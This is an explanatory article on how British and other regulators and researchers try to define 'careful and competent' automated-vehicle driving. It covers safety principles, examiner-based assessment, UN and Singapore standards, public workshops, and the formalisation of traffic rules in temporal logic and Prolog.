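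CIHT told the department that "be considerate" was not strong enough, and that AVs must prioritise vulnerable road users. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that their law firm objected similarly that the phrase seems weaker than the careful and competent standard it is supposed to explain. Both objections concern how much the principle demands, not how to test it. "Prioritise" is somewhat easier to test because it suggests who should go first, but a car could arguably prioritise a cyclist by waiting for her to clear a junction even if it had driven right up behind her.

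The vagueness matters less than it would in software because the statement is guidance for a minister, who can exercise judgement about a particular vehicle. The guidance is less useful to a developer deciding what to build.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and there was no final statement by mid-October. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department had not yet analysed the responses, and Parliament must approve the final text before it takes effect.

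### Why the draft has no numerical target

A respondent to the call for evidence and a workshop participant suggested a numerical standard instead. For example, an AV might need to have *x*% fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest *y*% of them. The Department for Transport gave three main reasons for not setting one.

One is the amount of driving it would take. Suppose that careful human drivers have a serious collision once in every 10 million miles, a figure chosen only for illustration. If collisions happen independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*λm*). For a fleet with a clean record to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below *λ*, that chance can be at most 5%, which gives

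*m* ≥ ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*

or about 30 million miles. A pilot fleet of 50 cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would need more than 16 years. To show that it had halved the human rate, it would need twice as long, and a single collision would lengthen the wait further. Driverless fleets in the United States have covered distances of this order, but Great Britain has no deployment at scale, and the department doesn't expect early ones to produce enough data.

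The department also found no satisfactory benchmark. Collision rates differ between types of road, so a fair comparison needs human figures for the roads the AV will use, but local figures are sparse. Some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes regional comparisons less reliable even if national trends are sound. Collision statistics also become available only after vehicles have been driving, but the Secretary of State has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before then.

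These are good reasons not to make a collision target a condition of entry. They are much weaker reasons not to set one for later, once a fleet has built up some mileage, and the Act already requires annual monitoring of safety outcomes. Without a target, the department is relying on its stated assumption that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, AVs as a group will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This seems plausible, but the behaviours are proxies for safety, and a vehicle could do well on all of them and still have a rare fault that a human driver wouldn't have. Principle 6 is worded as a behaviour but describes an outcome, since nobody can tell from one car's test drive whether it improves road safety in Great Britain.

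Many of those who wanted more precision asked for measurements of the vehicle rather than a collision target. ITS UK (2025), a transport technology association, wanted developers to compare their systems with top human drivers on reaction time and hazard response, and to submit a quantitative risk profile. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK supported the draft but still wanted clear definitions and objective metrics. APIL, which represents injury lawyers, also asked for objective metrics. MCIA, which represents the motorcycle industry, called in *Autonomous Vehicles* for enforceable technical requirements because AVs still struggle to detect motorcycles consistently.

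This approach works well for detection and reaction time. It's less clear what to measure in the narrow street, where an AV that reacts very quickly can still drive up too fast and frighten the van's driver.

In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of the 80 responses to the call for evidence, some respondents suggested that regulators check before deployment whether the developer had followed good practice in design, testing and safety engineering, and compare the vehicle with human drivers afterwards, as data came in. That avoids the problem of mileage, but the public would be sharing the road with the AV before regulators made the comparison. Others thought comparison with humans was unambitious, and pointed out that people hold railways and airlines to stricter standards.

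The technology trade association techUK thought behaviours were the right choice. It also asked for further guidance, and for regulators to judge classes of behaviour proportionately and in context. This would give developers more certainty about what the principles mean and leave regulators some discretion in applying them, but it may be hard to provide much of both.

### Asking driving examiners to judge

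The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs Britain's driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) approves vehicles. According to the Department for Transport, the two agencies have developed a set of behavioural competencies for AVs by taking the framework they use to assess driving examiners and applying it to the behaviour of a vehicle.

The agencies will first use the behavioural competencies on pilots without a safety driver, and the Department for Transport expects the competencies to help with full authorisation later. According to the department's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), an applicant must show that its system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Officials audit the company's processes, assess its safety case and then run their own spot checks on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The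 competencies are a supporting assessment alongside these steps.

The consultation paper doesn't list the competencies, but the test for human examiners gives some idea of what they might be like. The Department for Transport (2025) tells applicants to expect a drive of about 45 minutes on various types of road, including a stretch of independent driving and a reversing manoeuvre. For about five minutes, they must talk through what they observe, how they prioritise risks and what they plan to do. The assessor marks them on 12 competencies, the first of which is use of the controls. Some of these assume a driver with hands and feet, so they would need rewriting for an autonomous vehicle.

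The talk-through is perhaps the most useful part to carry over, because it can show whether a driver slowed for a good reason or by luck. CIHT has proposed a version for AVs called Digital Commentary Driving, in which the vehicle continuously records its perceptions, decisions and reactions in a standard format. An examiner could then check whether the AV slowed for the van or for a shadow on the road.

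In 2026 the DVSA advertised for staff to do this work, under the job title *Connected and Automated Mobility Services (CAMS) Automated Vehicle Driving Standards Specialist*. Applicants had to hold a warrant to test drivers of cars, trucks or buses. The job includes evaluating how automated systems behave and sharing the findings with the VCA.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for systems that keep a car in its lane. According to the Department for Transport, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the examiner training programme at the CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that standard in several categories. This definition specifies how far above average the imagined driver is, which the British draft leaves open.

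Nobody can write down everything a good driver knows, so it makes sense to use examiners, who can recognise an inconsiderate approach to a narrow street without a complete code. But they can infer less from a test drive when the driver is an AV. A person who handles 45 minutes of varied traffic well can probably handle many other situations, since human abilities tend to go together. An AV might drive those 45 minutes perfectly and then fail to recognise a horse-drawn carriage. So an examiner's verdict probably shows more about how considerately an AV drives than about its safety in rare situations, for which the agencies still need large numbers of simulated and staged tests.

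### The UN regulations and Singapore's TR 68

The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems uses the same imagined driver as its standard, requiring "as a general concept" that an automated system be no less safe than a human who drives competently and carefully. Much of the rest sets requirements for the manufacturer, which must have a safety management system, a structured safety case, credible test methods and arrangements for monitoring vehicles in service. The regulation was still a draft when the Department for Transport described it in June 2026, and would come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

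The older UN Regulation 157 is far more specific. It came into force in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping systems on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h, the original limit for these systems. The minimum gap rises from 1.2 seconds (6.7 metres) at 20 km/h to 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h.

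The regulation also contains a formula for when the system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in ahead. The requirement applies if, at a defined moment in the manoeuvre, the time to collision (TTC) is greater than a threshold that depends on the closing speed *v*:

TTC > *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term comes from the braking distance. A car closing at speed *v* and braking at 6 m/s² needs a distance of *v*²/(2 × 6) to lose that speed, and dividing by *v* turns the distance into a time. The second term allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. If the other driver leaves less time than that, the regulation doesn't require the system to avoid the collision, only to limit the harm.

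Guidance in Regulation 157 models the competent and careful driver numerically. When a car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). An engineer can run the model through thousands of simulated cut-ins and compare the results with the AV's. In another document, "careful and competent" instead means the kind of driving an examiner would pass.

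Regulators could be this exact because they restricted the rules to roads with a central barrier and no cyclists, where there is no oncoming traffic and most interactions come down to speeds and gaps. But Britain's Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on roads with faster traffic, so a system that kept a 1.6-second gap at 60 km/h could comply with Regulation 157 and arguably still fall short of draft principle 1.

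Singapore has tried an approach between a general principle and a formula. The first part of Technical Reference 68 (TR 68), a provisional national standard from 2019, covers basic driving behaviour and interprets the country's road rules for AVs. This helps because many road rules assume a human driver who can make eye contact or signal by hand, and someone has to decide what an AV should do instead. Under the British draft, AVs are to follow the Highway Code, but the draft does not interpret it, so two developers could read Rule 163 differently and both believe they had complied.

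### What the public means by careful and competent

The department also paid for research into what the phrase means to people outside the industry. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility reported the results in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). The researchers ran six workshops for a total of 84 people, with separate groups of drivers and non-drivers for Leicester, Stirling and the villages around Acle in Norfolk. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures, sorted scenarios and types of evidence, discussed a journey to hospital, and filled in surveys before and after.

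People found it easy to describe a careful and competent driver, almost entirely through behaviour. They said such a driver anticipates hazards, follows the rules, suits the speed to the conditions and treats other people with consideration. Hardly anyone mentioned collision rates unprompted. Urban drivers wanted to add "considerate" as a third C. A driver in Stirling wondered where courtesy fitted in, since letting someone out of a junction is polite, "but is that careful or competent?" Another group thought drivers could confuse others by being too polite.

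The groups differed more on what an AV would have to do. The table lists some of the expectations the researchers recorded.

| Place | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Leicester (urban) | Read other drivers' body language, cope with potholes, be considerate | Show common sense, explain to passengers what the vehicle is doing |
| Stirling (semi-urban) | Drive with a "human touch", acknowledge other drivers | Keep clear of cyclists, cope with snow, enter roundabouts without dithering |
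| Acle (rural) | Understand hand signals and headlight flashes, cross road markings when necessary, avoid frustrating others | Follow the Highway Code very closely, react proportionately to things like birds |

Rural drivers also mentioned farm machinery, wildlife and reversing on single-track lanes, while people in towns talked more about pedestrians and other road users. This supports judging an AV within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. But for the same roads in Acle, the group of drivers wanted an AV to cross a road marking where a safe manoeuvre required it, while the group of non-drivers wanted it to depart from the Code only to avoid an accident. An AV stuck behind a slow-moving tractor on a road with a solid centre line might have to disappoint one of the groups. An AV that understood a headlight flash as people in Acle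 do would also have to act on a signal that the Code warns drivers not to rely on.

Some of the qualities people asked for were even harder to specify. Several groups mentioned common sense or intuition, and seem to have meant noticing from small cues that another driver is about to do something. A developer could turn part of this into a requirement to predict lane changes or pedestrians' movements. The Department for Transport's researchers accepted that such qualities would be hard to formalise and recommended more work on them.

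Participants also rarely accepted any excuse for the road incidents they were shown, and usually thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Some thought AVs should make no mistakes, though one group of non-drivers argued for giving AVs some of the leniency people give human drivers. However, the researchers point out that they had already told participants the benchmark was a high one, so the strict verdicts partly reflect the briefing.

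The same caution applies to the survey results. Before the workshops, 38% of participants considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for AVs, and afterwards 73% did. During the workshops, facilitators showed them a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Without that explanation, people disagreed widely about how high the standard was. One participant in Stirling thought half of all drivers met it, while others thought it should mean the top 5%. Participants who supported the phrase were therefore largely supporting a particular explanation of it, which most of the public will never hear.

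The Department for Transport cites the workshops in support of building its principles from behaviours. The findings do support that, but not leaving out numbers altogether. Of the 84 participants, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audits as a sign that an AV was safe, 16 chose real-world outcomes such as collision data, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The researchers recommended defining robust outcome measures as well as behaviours, but the draft statement adds no outcome measures to the two broad aims in the Act.

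The workshops had 84 participants, who were not a representative sample, so the results can't show how common these views are in Britain. They are better evidence of the range of people's concerns and of which words people misunderstand. A larger survey could fix the sampling, but most respondents would still be describing AVs they had never seen. Someone who says an AV should be considerate might object when one in front of them waits ten seconds to give way.

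### What experts say about everyday cases

For *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 AV experts about more specific, everyday situations where people's interests conflict and no option is clearly best. They wanted to know which human reasons an AV's manoeuvres should respond to. A reason could be a value, intention or expectation held by a passenger, another road user or a policymaker. The researchers grouped the answers into 13 categories.

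One of the cases was overtaking a cyclist. An AV behind a slow bicycle can stay there, which delays its passengers and may make the cyclist nervous, or it can pass, which may mean moving into the oncoming lane. The experts consistently put safety first, but they accepted that strictly following traffic rules might sometimes be the wrong choice. How much weight they gave to efficiency, comfort and public acceptance depended on the situation.

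The interviews come closer than the workshops to what a planner needs, because the experts had to consider which priorities should yield to others in a particular case. But "safety first" is an incomplete instruction. Almost any overtaking adds a little risk, so an AV that followed the instruction literally might stay behind the bicycle for miles. The experts presumably meant that the AV should pass once the risk was low enough, but 18 interviews can't establish how low that is or what the cyclist would prefer. To learn what cyclists prefer, researchers would need to vary the gap and the passing speed and record how cyclists respond. Someone would still have to decide how much discomfort is acceptable for the sake of the people waiting behind.

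## Writing a driving directive as a formal rule

After someone defines "plenty of room" for a cyclist as 1.5 metres, an engineer still has to write the directive so that a computer can tell whether a stretch of driving complies. This means specifying when the directive applies, what counts as complying, and what to record when the vehicle fails to comply.

### The parts of a formal rule

Motional, which operates an AV service in Nevada, and Kontrol, which makes software for checking whether vehicles obey traffic law, agreed on a four-part template. The table shows the template filled in for a speed limit.

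| Part | What it contains | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and source | The purpose of the rule and the text it comes from | Comply with the legal maximum, as set by traffic law |
| Scope | The conditions in which the rule applies | Any road with a legal speed limit |
| Formulation | A logical statement that is either true or false of the driving | *v*(*t*) ≤ *v*ₘₐₓ(*t*) at every time *t* |
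| Violation metric | A number for how badly the vehicle broke the rule | Increases with the excess speed |

A speed limit is easy to write as a formal rule because the law sets the number and a car can measure its own speed. The rule still needs a violation metric, because a planner that can't satisfy every rule has to look for the smallest breach. Suppose one AV drives 5 mph over the limit for 20 seconds and another drives 20 mph over it for 5 seconds. If the metric adds up the excess speed over time, both score 100. If it squares the excess first, they score 500 and 2,000. Squaring is probably closer to how people think about speeding, but the speed limit itself doesn't determine which version to use.

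Formulating a rule can also be difficult. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cited an experiment in coding speed limits, which found that even narrow rules can be "troublingly indeterminate in practice". One question is whether to build in the tolerance that police usually allow above the limit. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the field by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), reports that McLachlan and colleagues built in a tolerance of 5%.

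### Temporal logic

A computer can check a speed limit one moment at a time. Many other directives concern order or timing, such as signalling before a turn or waiting until a light is green. Engineers often write these in temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→).

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
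| G *p* | Always: *p* holds at every moment from now on | G(speed ≤ limit) |
| F *p* | Eventually: *p* holds now or at some later moment | F stopped |
| *p* U *q* | Until: *p* holds until *q* becomes true | stopped U green |
| P *p* | *p* held at some earlier moment | P signalling |
| F[0,5] *p* | *p* holds at some moment within the next 5 seconds | F[0,5] stopped |

The time limits in the last row are important because without one, a car that ran a red light and stopped an hour later would satisfy "F stopped". Linear temporal logic has no such limits, but metric temporal logic lets the engineer attach a time interval to any operator.

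Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, give the example of a driver who wants to overtake and should use the turn signal beforehand for *t* seconds. They write it as:

G( overtake(ego, other) → P[0,*t*] turn_signal(ego) )

From left to right, the symbols mean:

- G: at every moment of the drive, the statement in the outer brackets is true.
- overtake(ego, other): the AV, which engineers usually call the ego vehicle, is overtaking another vehicle. A statement like this about named objects is a predicate.
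- →: if that is so, what follows must be true as well. The rule requires nothing at moments when the AV isn't overtaking.
- P[0,*t*]: at some moment in the last *t* seconds,
- turn_signal(ego): the AV's turn signal was on.

This doesn't quite match the directive, because as Manas and colleagues define P, the signal has to be on at only one moment in the interval, so a single flash would be enough. An engineer could fix this by writing ¬P[0,*t*] ¬turn_signal(ego), which means that the signal was on throughout the last *t* seconds. But if the overtaking predicate stays true until the AV is past the other car, the corrected rule makes the AV keep signalling the whole way. The predicate should therefore be true only at the moment the AV starts to pull out. Both mistakes are easy to make, and a lawyer who approved the English sentence would probably not notice them in the symbols.

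### How far a rule is met or missed

A verdict of true or false doesn't help a planner choose between two trajectories that both comply, or between two that both don't. Signal temporal logic, a version that works with measured quantities, can also produce a number called robustness. It is positive if the driving satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. For a limit of 30 mph, the margin at each moment is 30 minus the speed. A few conventions then give the robustness *ρ* of longer formulas:

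- *ρ*(G *p*) is the smallest value of *ρ*(*p*) over the period.
- *ρ*(F *p*) is the largest value of *ρ*(*p*) over the period.
- *ρ*(*p* ∧ *q*) is the smaller of *ρ*(*p*) and *ρ*(*q*).
- *ρ*(¬*p*) is −*ρ*(*p*).

If an AV's speed is 27, 29, 31 and then 28 mph, its margins under the rule "always at or below 30 mph" are 3, 1, −1 and 2, so the rule's robustness is −1, the smallest margin.

The survey by Manas and colleagues recommends robustness for requirements like keeping a "sufficient" distance, where the margin matters. It also describes how Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network on robustness values to recognise when another driver was about to break a rule, which improved predictions of illegal lane changes in motorway data.

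Robustness is a rather crude violation metric, however, because it reflects only the worst moment. An AV that exceeds the limit by 1 mph for a second gets the same −1 as one that does so for an hour. A rule that covers both speed and distance is also a problem, because whether 3 mph or 2 metres is smaller depends on the units. Somebody has to put speed and distance on a common scale, which again means deciding how much each matters.

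### Finding numbers for vague terms

A predicate such as "overtake" has no meaning in a formal rule until an engineer supplies a test for it. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) had to find many such tests when they wrote an early set of rules for German dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They split each legal rule into a premise and a conclusion, in the form G(premise → conclusion), and added each exception to the premise with a "not" in front of it. For instance, the ban on passing on the right applies if the AV is not in an acceleration lane, not in a diverging lane and not in dense traffic. A further exception applies in built-up areas, except on motorways.

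Esterle and colleagues took some of the definitions from court rulings. Germany's StVO doesn't define overtaking, but a 1968 ruling established that passing another vehicle is enough. The StVO also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. Courts had set a minimum difference of 10 km/h for trucks, and they used it for cars as well because they had no other figure. They found no usable legal figure for "dense" traffic. In their tests, they counted traffic as dense when a vehicle had at least eight others within 20 metres.

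Other researchers have used rules of thumb or data on how people drive. According to the 2025 survey, Maierhofer and colleagues worked with lawyers on "sufficient distance" and drew on a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Yu and colleagues studied hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car has to stray sideways before it typically interferes with others. A court's figure has more authority, but the court may have been answering a different question, as with the trucks. A figure based on traffic data reflects how people drive, including their bad driving.

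Esterle and colleagues then checked their rules against recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Where a lane ended, about 1% of vehicles in the German recording and more than 2% in the Chinese one failed to merge alternately. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the car behind.

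It is hard to tell how much these figures reflect bad driving and how much they reflect the rules. Esterle and colleagues thought a violation rate near 100% would probably indicate an error in the formula, and the recordings helped them correct their predicates. A rate of 25% could mean that many drivers cut in dangerously, or that the formula is too strict for merging traffic, where the driver behind often expects the move and slows down. The figures also depend on the assumptions. Esterle and colleagues counted many more distance violations than an earlier study, which they attributed to allowing one second for the driver to react.

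### A strict and a lenient version of one rule

Engineers don't always have to settle on a single definition. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022) include an account of a larger German project by Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center. Westhofen's team worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. They identified more than 160 rules in the StVO that matter for motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms.

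The rules required more than 600 terms. The team assumed that an AV could observe about half of them directly (another vehicle, for example) and defined the other half using those. Fewer than 60 terms lacked a complete definition, about half of them because the legal concept was vague. Because rules share terms, these gaps left 38% of the 111 rules incomplete.

For many vague terms, the team wrote both a necessary condition, which must hold if the term applies, and a sufficient condition, which guarantees that it applies. Their example is the rule that a driver must "generally" keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or setting off after waiting in traffic, and nobody can list them all. The necessary condition for the rule to apply is that neither vehicle belongs to a convoy. The sufficient condition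 also requires the vehicle behind to be travelling faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h).

To be certain that a driver has complied, the software uses the necessary condition and demands enough distance wherever the rule might apply. To be certain of a violation, it uses the sufficient condition and looks only at cases where the rule definitely applies. This gives four possible results:

| Situation | Result |
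|---|---|
| Enough distance | Complies |
| Too close, in a convoy | Complies, because the rule doesn't apply |
| Too close, no convoy, faster than 10 m/s | Violates |
| Too close, no convoy, 10 m/s or slower | Undecided |

With these two conditions, software can sort thousands of simulated drives without anyone having to define "generally" precisely, and lawyers need to review only the undecided ones. The conditions also help catch mistakes, because any drive that meets the sufficient condition must also meet the necessary one. If the team had forgotten to mention convoys in the sufficient condition, a car following closely in a fast convoy would both comply with the rule and violate it, and a computer can search for such contradictions.

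The undecided cases are still a problem because the vehicle has to act in them. On a motorway, 36 km/h or less usually means congestion. To be certain of complying, an AV would have to keep its full stopping distance in a slow queue, and other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap. "Enough distance" is also less definite than it appears in the table, because stopping distance depends on tyres, road surface, weather and temperature, and the team could define it only in part.

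"Considerate" could also have two versions. An AV is certainly considerate if an oncoming van never has to slow down for it, and certainly inconsiderate if the van has to reverse for no good reason, but most of the difficult cases lie between these.

Westhofen and colleagues think the main difficulty is getting lawyers and engineers to mean the same thing by the same word, which they call the congruence problem. For example, an engineer might train a car to recognise vehicles using only pictures of vehicles with ordinary wheels, while the lawyer who approved the distance rule assumed that "vehicle" included trains and trams. The formula would be correct, but the AV might still drive too close to a tram. They doubt that perfect agreement is achievable, so they aim for a system that rarely judges driving lawful when a lawyer wouldn't. They also recommend recording every definition so that people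 can trace such mismatches.

### Translating legal text with language models

Most projects so far cover only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals. The survey by Manas and colleagues calls it daunting to encode a country's whole code and keep it up to date. Language models might make this much quicker. In TR2MTL, the model receives a list of permitted operators and two example translations broken down into steps, then translates a new rule the same way. A person chooses or edits the result.

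Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured how often a model gets such translations right. They had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They then judged whether each program ran and was faithful to the original rule.

| Method | What the model received | Correct out of 20 |
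|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | The rule in ordinary English, with 19 examples | 12 |
| Logical English | The rule in a restricted, more logical English, with 19 examples | 11 |
| Four stages | The rule in ordinary English, with no examples but detailed instructions | 15 |

The four-stage method instructed the model to identify who does what and under which conditions, describe the scene, write the logic, and present everything with an explanation. Describing the scene adds facts the rule leaves unstated, such as that the line separates two directions of traffic. Some errors were simple, such as when direct translation turned a lane for going straight ahead *or* left into one for going straight ahead *and* left. All three methods failed on a rule that a driver must not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because they did not connect the narrow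 lane to the ban.

This was a small test, on rules about a single road marking, and the best method beat direct translation by only three rules. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes in the logic. But a better model wouldn't solve the problem of vague terms. GPT-4.1 often translated these into predicates such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle), without specifying what distance is safe. This is an accurate translation, since the law doesn't specify it either, but an AV can't use the predicate until somebody defines how to check it. Prolog caused further errors because it has no built-in operators for time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition.

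Someone who understands both the law and the logic must therefore check each rule, and a wrong rule that runs without an error message is easy to miss. The survey describes a safer approach, in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and a program converts them to logic in a fixed way. Irvine (2023) developed a structured language for a similar purpose and tried it on rules from the Vienna Convention and the Highway Code.

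### Two teams and two Nevada rules

Experts also translate the same rule differently. After agreeing on their template, Motional and Kontrol independently formalised the same two Nevada traffic laws. The law on yielding at intersections depends heavily on judgement, while the one on turn signals gives distances in feet and looked much easier to formalise.

The two teams used similar mathematics for positions and times, but they read the laws differently. Motional tried to capture each law's purpose as well as its wording, and wrote broader and stricter rules than the text required. Kontrol kept as close to the text as possible and assumed that other laws covered anything the text left out, so its rules were narrow. Motional wanted a general description of good driving, whereas Kontrol mainly wanted to check a vehicle while it was moving. Kontrol therefore had to consider what information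 would be available at that moment and how quickly the software could process it.

The yielding law gives priority to a vehicle that has already entered the intersection from another road, but it doesn't define yielding. A formal rule first has to establish which vehicle must yield, which is unclear if two arrive together, or if one is much closer but the other is much faster. The rule also needs a conflict zone, the area that one vehicle must keep out of while the other is using it. This could be the whole intersection on a strict reading, or only the patch of road where the two paths cross on a more lenient one. If the AV enters while a car that has already crossed its path is still leaving the intersection, it breaks the strict rule but complies with the lenient one.

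Even if the teams agreed on the zone, they would have to predict where the other car was going, and many companies have their own methods for this. Two AVs with identical rules could therefore reach different results about whether one of them had yielded. Nevada law also requires drivers entering a highway to yield until they can proceed with "reasonable safety", which engineers would also have to define. A maneuver that is safe for an AV with good sensors and brakes may not be safe for a less capable one, although most people would expect both to follow the same rules.

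The turn-signal law requires drivers to signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and at least the last 300 feet elsewhere. The teams found several difficulties:

- The law applies to any turn "from a direct course". Read literally, this could include following a bend in the road.
- It sets no maximum distance. Kontrol therefore set none, while Motional took one from other sources, presumably because a signal that has been on for a mile tells other drivers very little.
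- The AV needs to know what kind of district it is in, so the rule affects what its map must contain.
- Software that checks the AV as it drives may keep only a short stretch of its path in memory, and so may not be able to tell when the signal came on.
- A driver who joins a road 80 feet before the next turn can't comply at all.

The signalling distance can also clash with another Nevada law, which forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. Outside business and residential districts, a driver would have to signal for 300 feet before the turn but could spend only 200 feet in the lane. The laws clash only if the move into the lane and the left turn are treated as separate manoeuvres, each with its own signal. A human driver would probably start signalling before the lane and leave the signal on until the turn, without noticing the conflict. An engineer has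 to decide whether one signal can count for both manoeuvres.

The companies listed the points on which readings can differ instead of publishing their two complete sets of rules, on the grounds that two interpretations might not represent the range a larger study would find. The list is useful to anyone drafting a rule, but it doesn't show how much the differences matter in practice. Measuring that would require running both versions on the same recorded drives and counting how often they disagreed. If they disagreed only when two cars arrived at almost the same moment, it would hardly matter which team's version a vehicle used.

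### A digital highway code

Government and industry could avoid such differences by agreeing on a single official translation. In 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered one such translation, a digital highway code. Out-Law News reported that they thought it "may be desirable" but "extremely difficult to produce", partly because of all the unstated exceptions.

Five AI, a British AV developer, was more optimistic. Its 2019 slides, *towards a digital highway code*, published by Connected Places Catapult, proposed a code that would be formal but open to inspection. The code would be broadly consistent with the existing Highway Code and unambiguous about how an AV plans to drive. Software would describe the scene around the vehicle in a standard vocabulary and look up the rules that apply to it. In fog, for example, the software might find that the conditions were beyond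 what the AV could handle.

The slides also collected Highway Code rules that would be awkward to formalise. Drivers should go slowly in a school area until they are clear of it, but the rule gives neither a speed nor a boundary. They should at least double the two-second gap on wet roads and increase it "still further" on icy ones. They should wait for a gap large enough to emerge safely from a junction. They should let others into and out of side roads, because blocking these adds to congestion. Five AI pointed out that rules meant to keep traffic moving can conflict with reducing risk. The side-road rule is also one of the Code's more considerate ones, and a developer concerned only with safety could easily leave it out.

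In its response to the commissions, Five AI argued that a digital code should specify what to achieve and leave developers to work out how. Its example was a maximum permitted risk of harming a pedestrian. This would allow for new technology, but it would pass much of the translation problem to developers. Two developers could calculate the risk differently and both claim to comply. A limit on risk also wouldn't determine when an AV should let someone out of a side road.

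Respondents were divided about a code, according to the commissions' 2019 analysis. Of the 93 who discussed it, 41 wanted more collaboration between regulators and developers, and only four argued against it, but several doubted that a digital code was possible or worth the effort. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders worried that a code could favour newcomers over companies that had already spent heavily on interpreting the rules themselves. Driverless Futures, a research project, cited Rule 163, which asks drivers to leave space for vulnerable road users. It argued that somebody would have to turn this into a distance, and that the choice could not be "value-free". The commissions encouraged the government to consider a forum where developers and regulators could work on guidance for vague terms.

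Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, thought a complete and unambiguous code was probably unachievable, because roads, weather and other people combine in endless ways. But it thought an AV could still use a machine-readable version of the main principles as one layer of its decision-making, much as human drivers use the Highway Code.

*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) begins to formalise two junction rules. In its version of Rule 170, an autonomous vehicle (AV) at a junction checks for pedestrians, possible collisions and a safe gap, and repeats the checks if any of them fails. The formula uses a symbol for the size of the gap, with no value set yet, because the size depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. If someone sets the value too high, the AV could keep checking until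 the traffic clears.

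## Leaving room for oncoming traffic, worked through with numbers

Turning the directive "leave room for oncoming traffic" into a rule an AV can use takes many decisions, even on a street with one row of parked cars and one van. The example below uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. They don't describe any real vehicle or regulation, though some can be checked against measurements of human driving.

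### What the Highway Code asks for

Rule 163 in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, on giving way to oncoming vehicles before passing parked ones, doesn't specify how close an oncoming vehicle must be for the rule to apply. Read literally, it would keep an AV waiting for a van 300 metres away, which would frustrate the drivers behind the AV and confuse the van's driver.

Under Rule 155 of *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a driver who sees someone coming on a road wide enough for only one vehicle should pull into a passing place on the left or wait opposite one on the right. Drivers should also give way to anyone coming uphill whenever they can, and reverse to a passing place if necessary. Under Rule 153, which covers chicanes and other traffic-calming features, drivers should give way where signs require it and leave cyclists and motorcyclists room to get through.

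The same chapter opens with a warning that the Code never gives anyone right of way and only advises drivers when to give way. So when the parked cars are on the van's side, the AV can expect the van to wait but can't count on it. The AV needs to make much the same check before it goes.

### Four terms to define

| Term | Working definition | Left for the designer to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow section | The stretch where the AV and the other vehicle cannot safely be side by side, including the length the AV needs to steer out and back in | How much space to leave between vehicles |
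| Oncoming vehicle | Any road user coming towards the AV who will reach the section soon enough to matter | How soon, and whether to count a car that may turn off first |
| Room | The AV is out of the section at least *T* seconds before the other vehicle gets there | *T* |
| Waiting place | A spot short of the section where the AV can stand without blocking the other vehicle's path | How far back |

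The first definition depends on the oncoming vehicle. Suppose the road is 6.5 metres wide and the parked cars take up 2 metres. An AV 2 metres wide and a van 2.2 metres wide then leave a total of 30 centimetres for three gaps: beside the parked cars, between the two vehicles and beside the far kerb. Most designers would call that too narrow. A motorcycle 0.9 metres wide would leave 1.6 metres, which might be enough at low speed.

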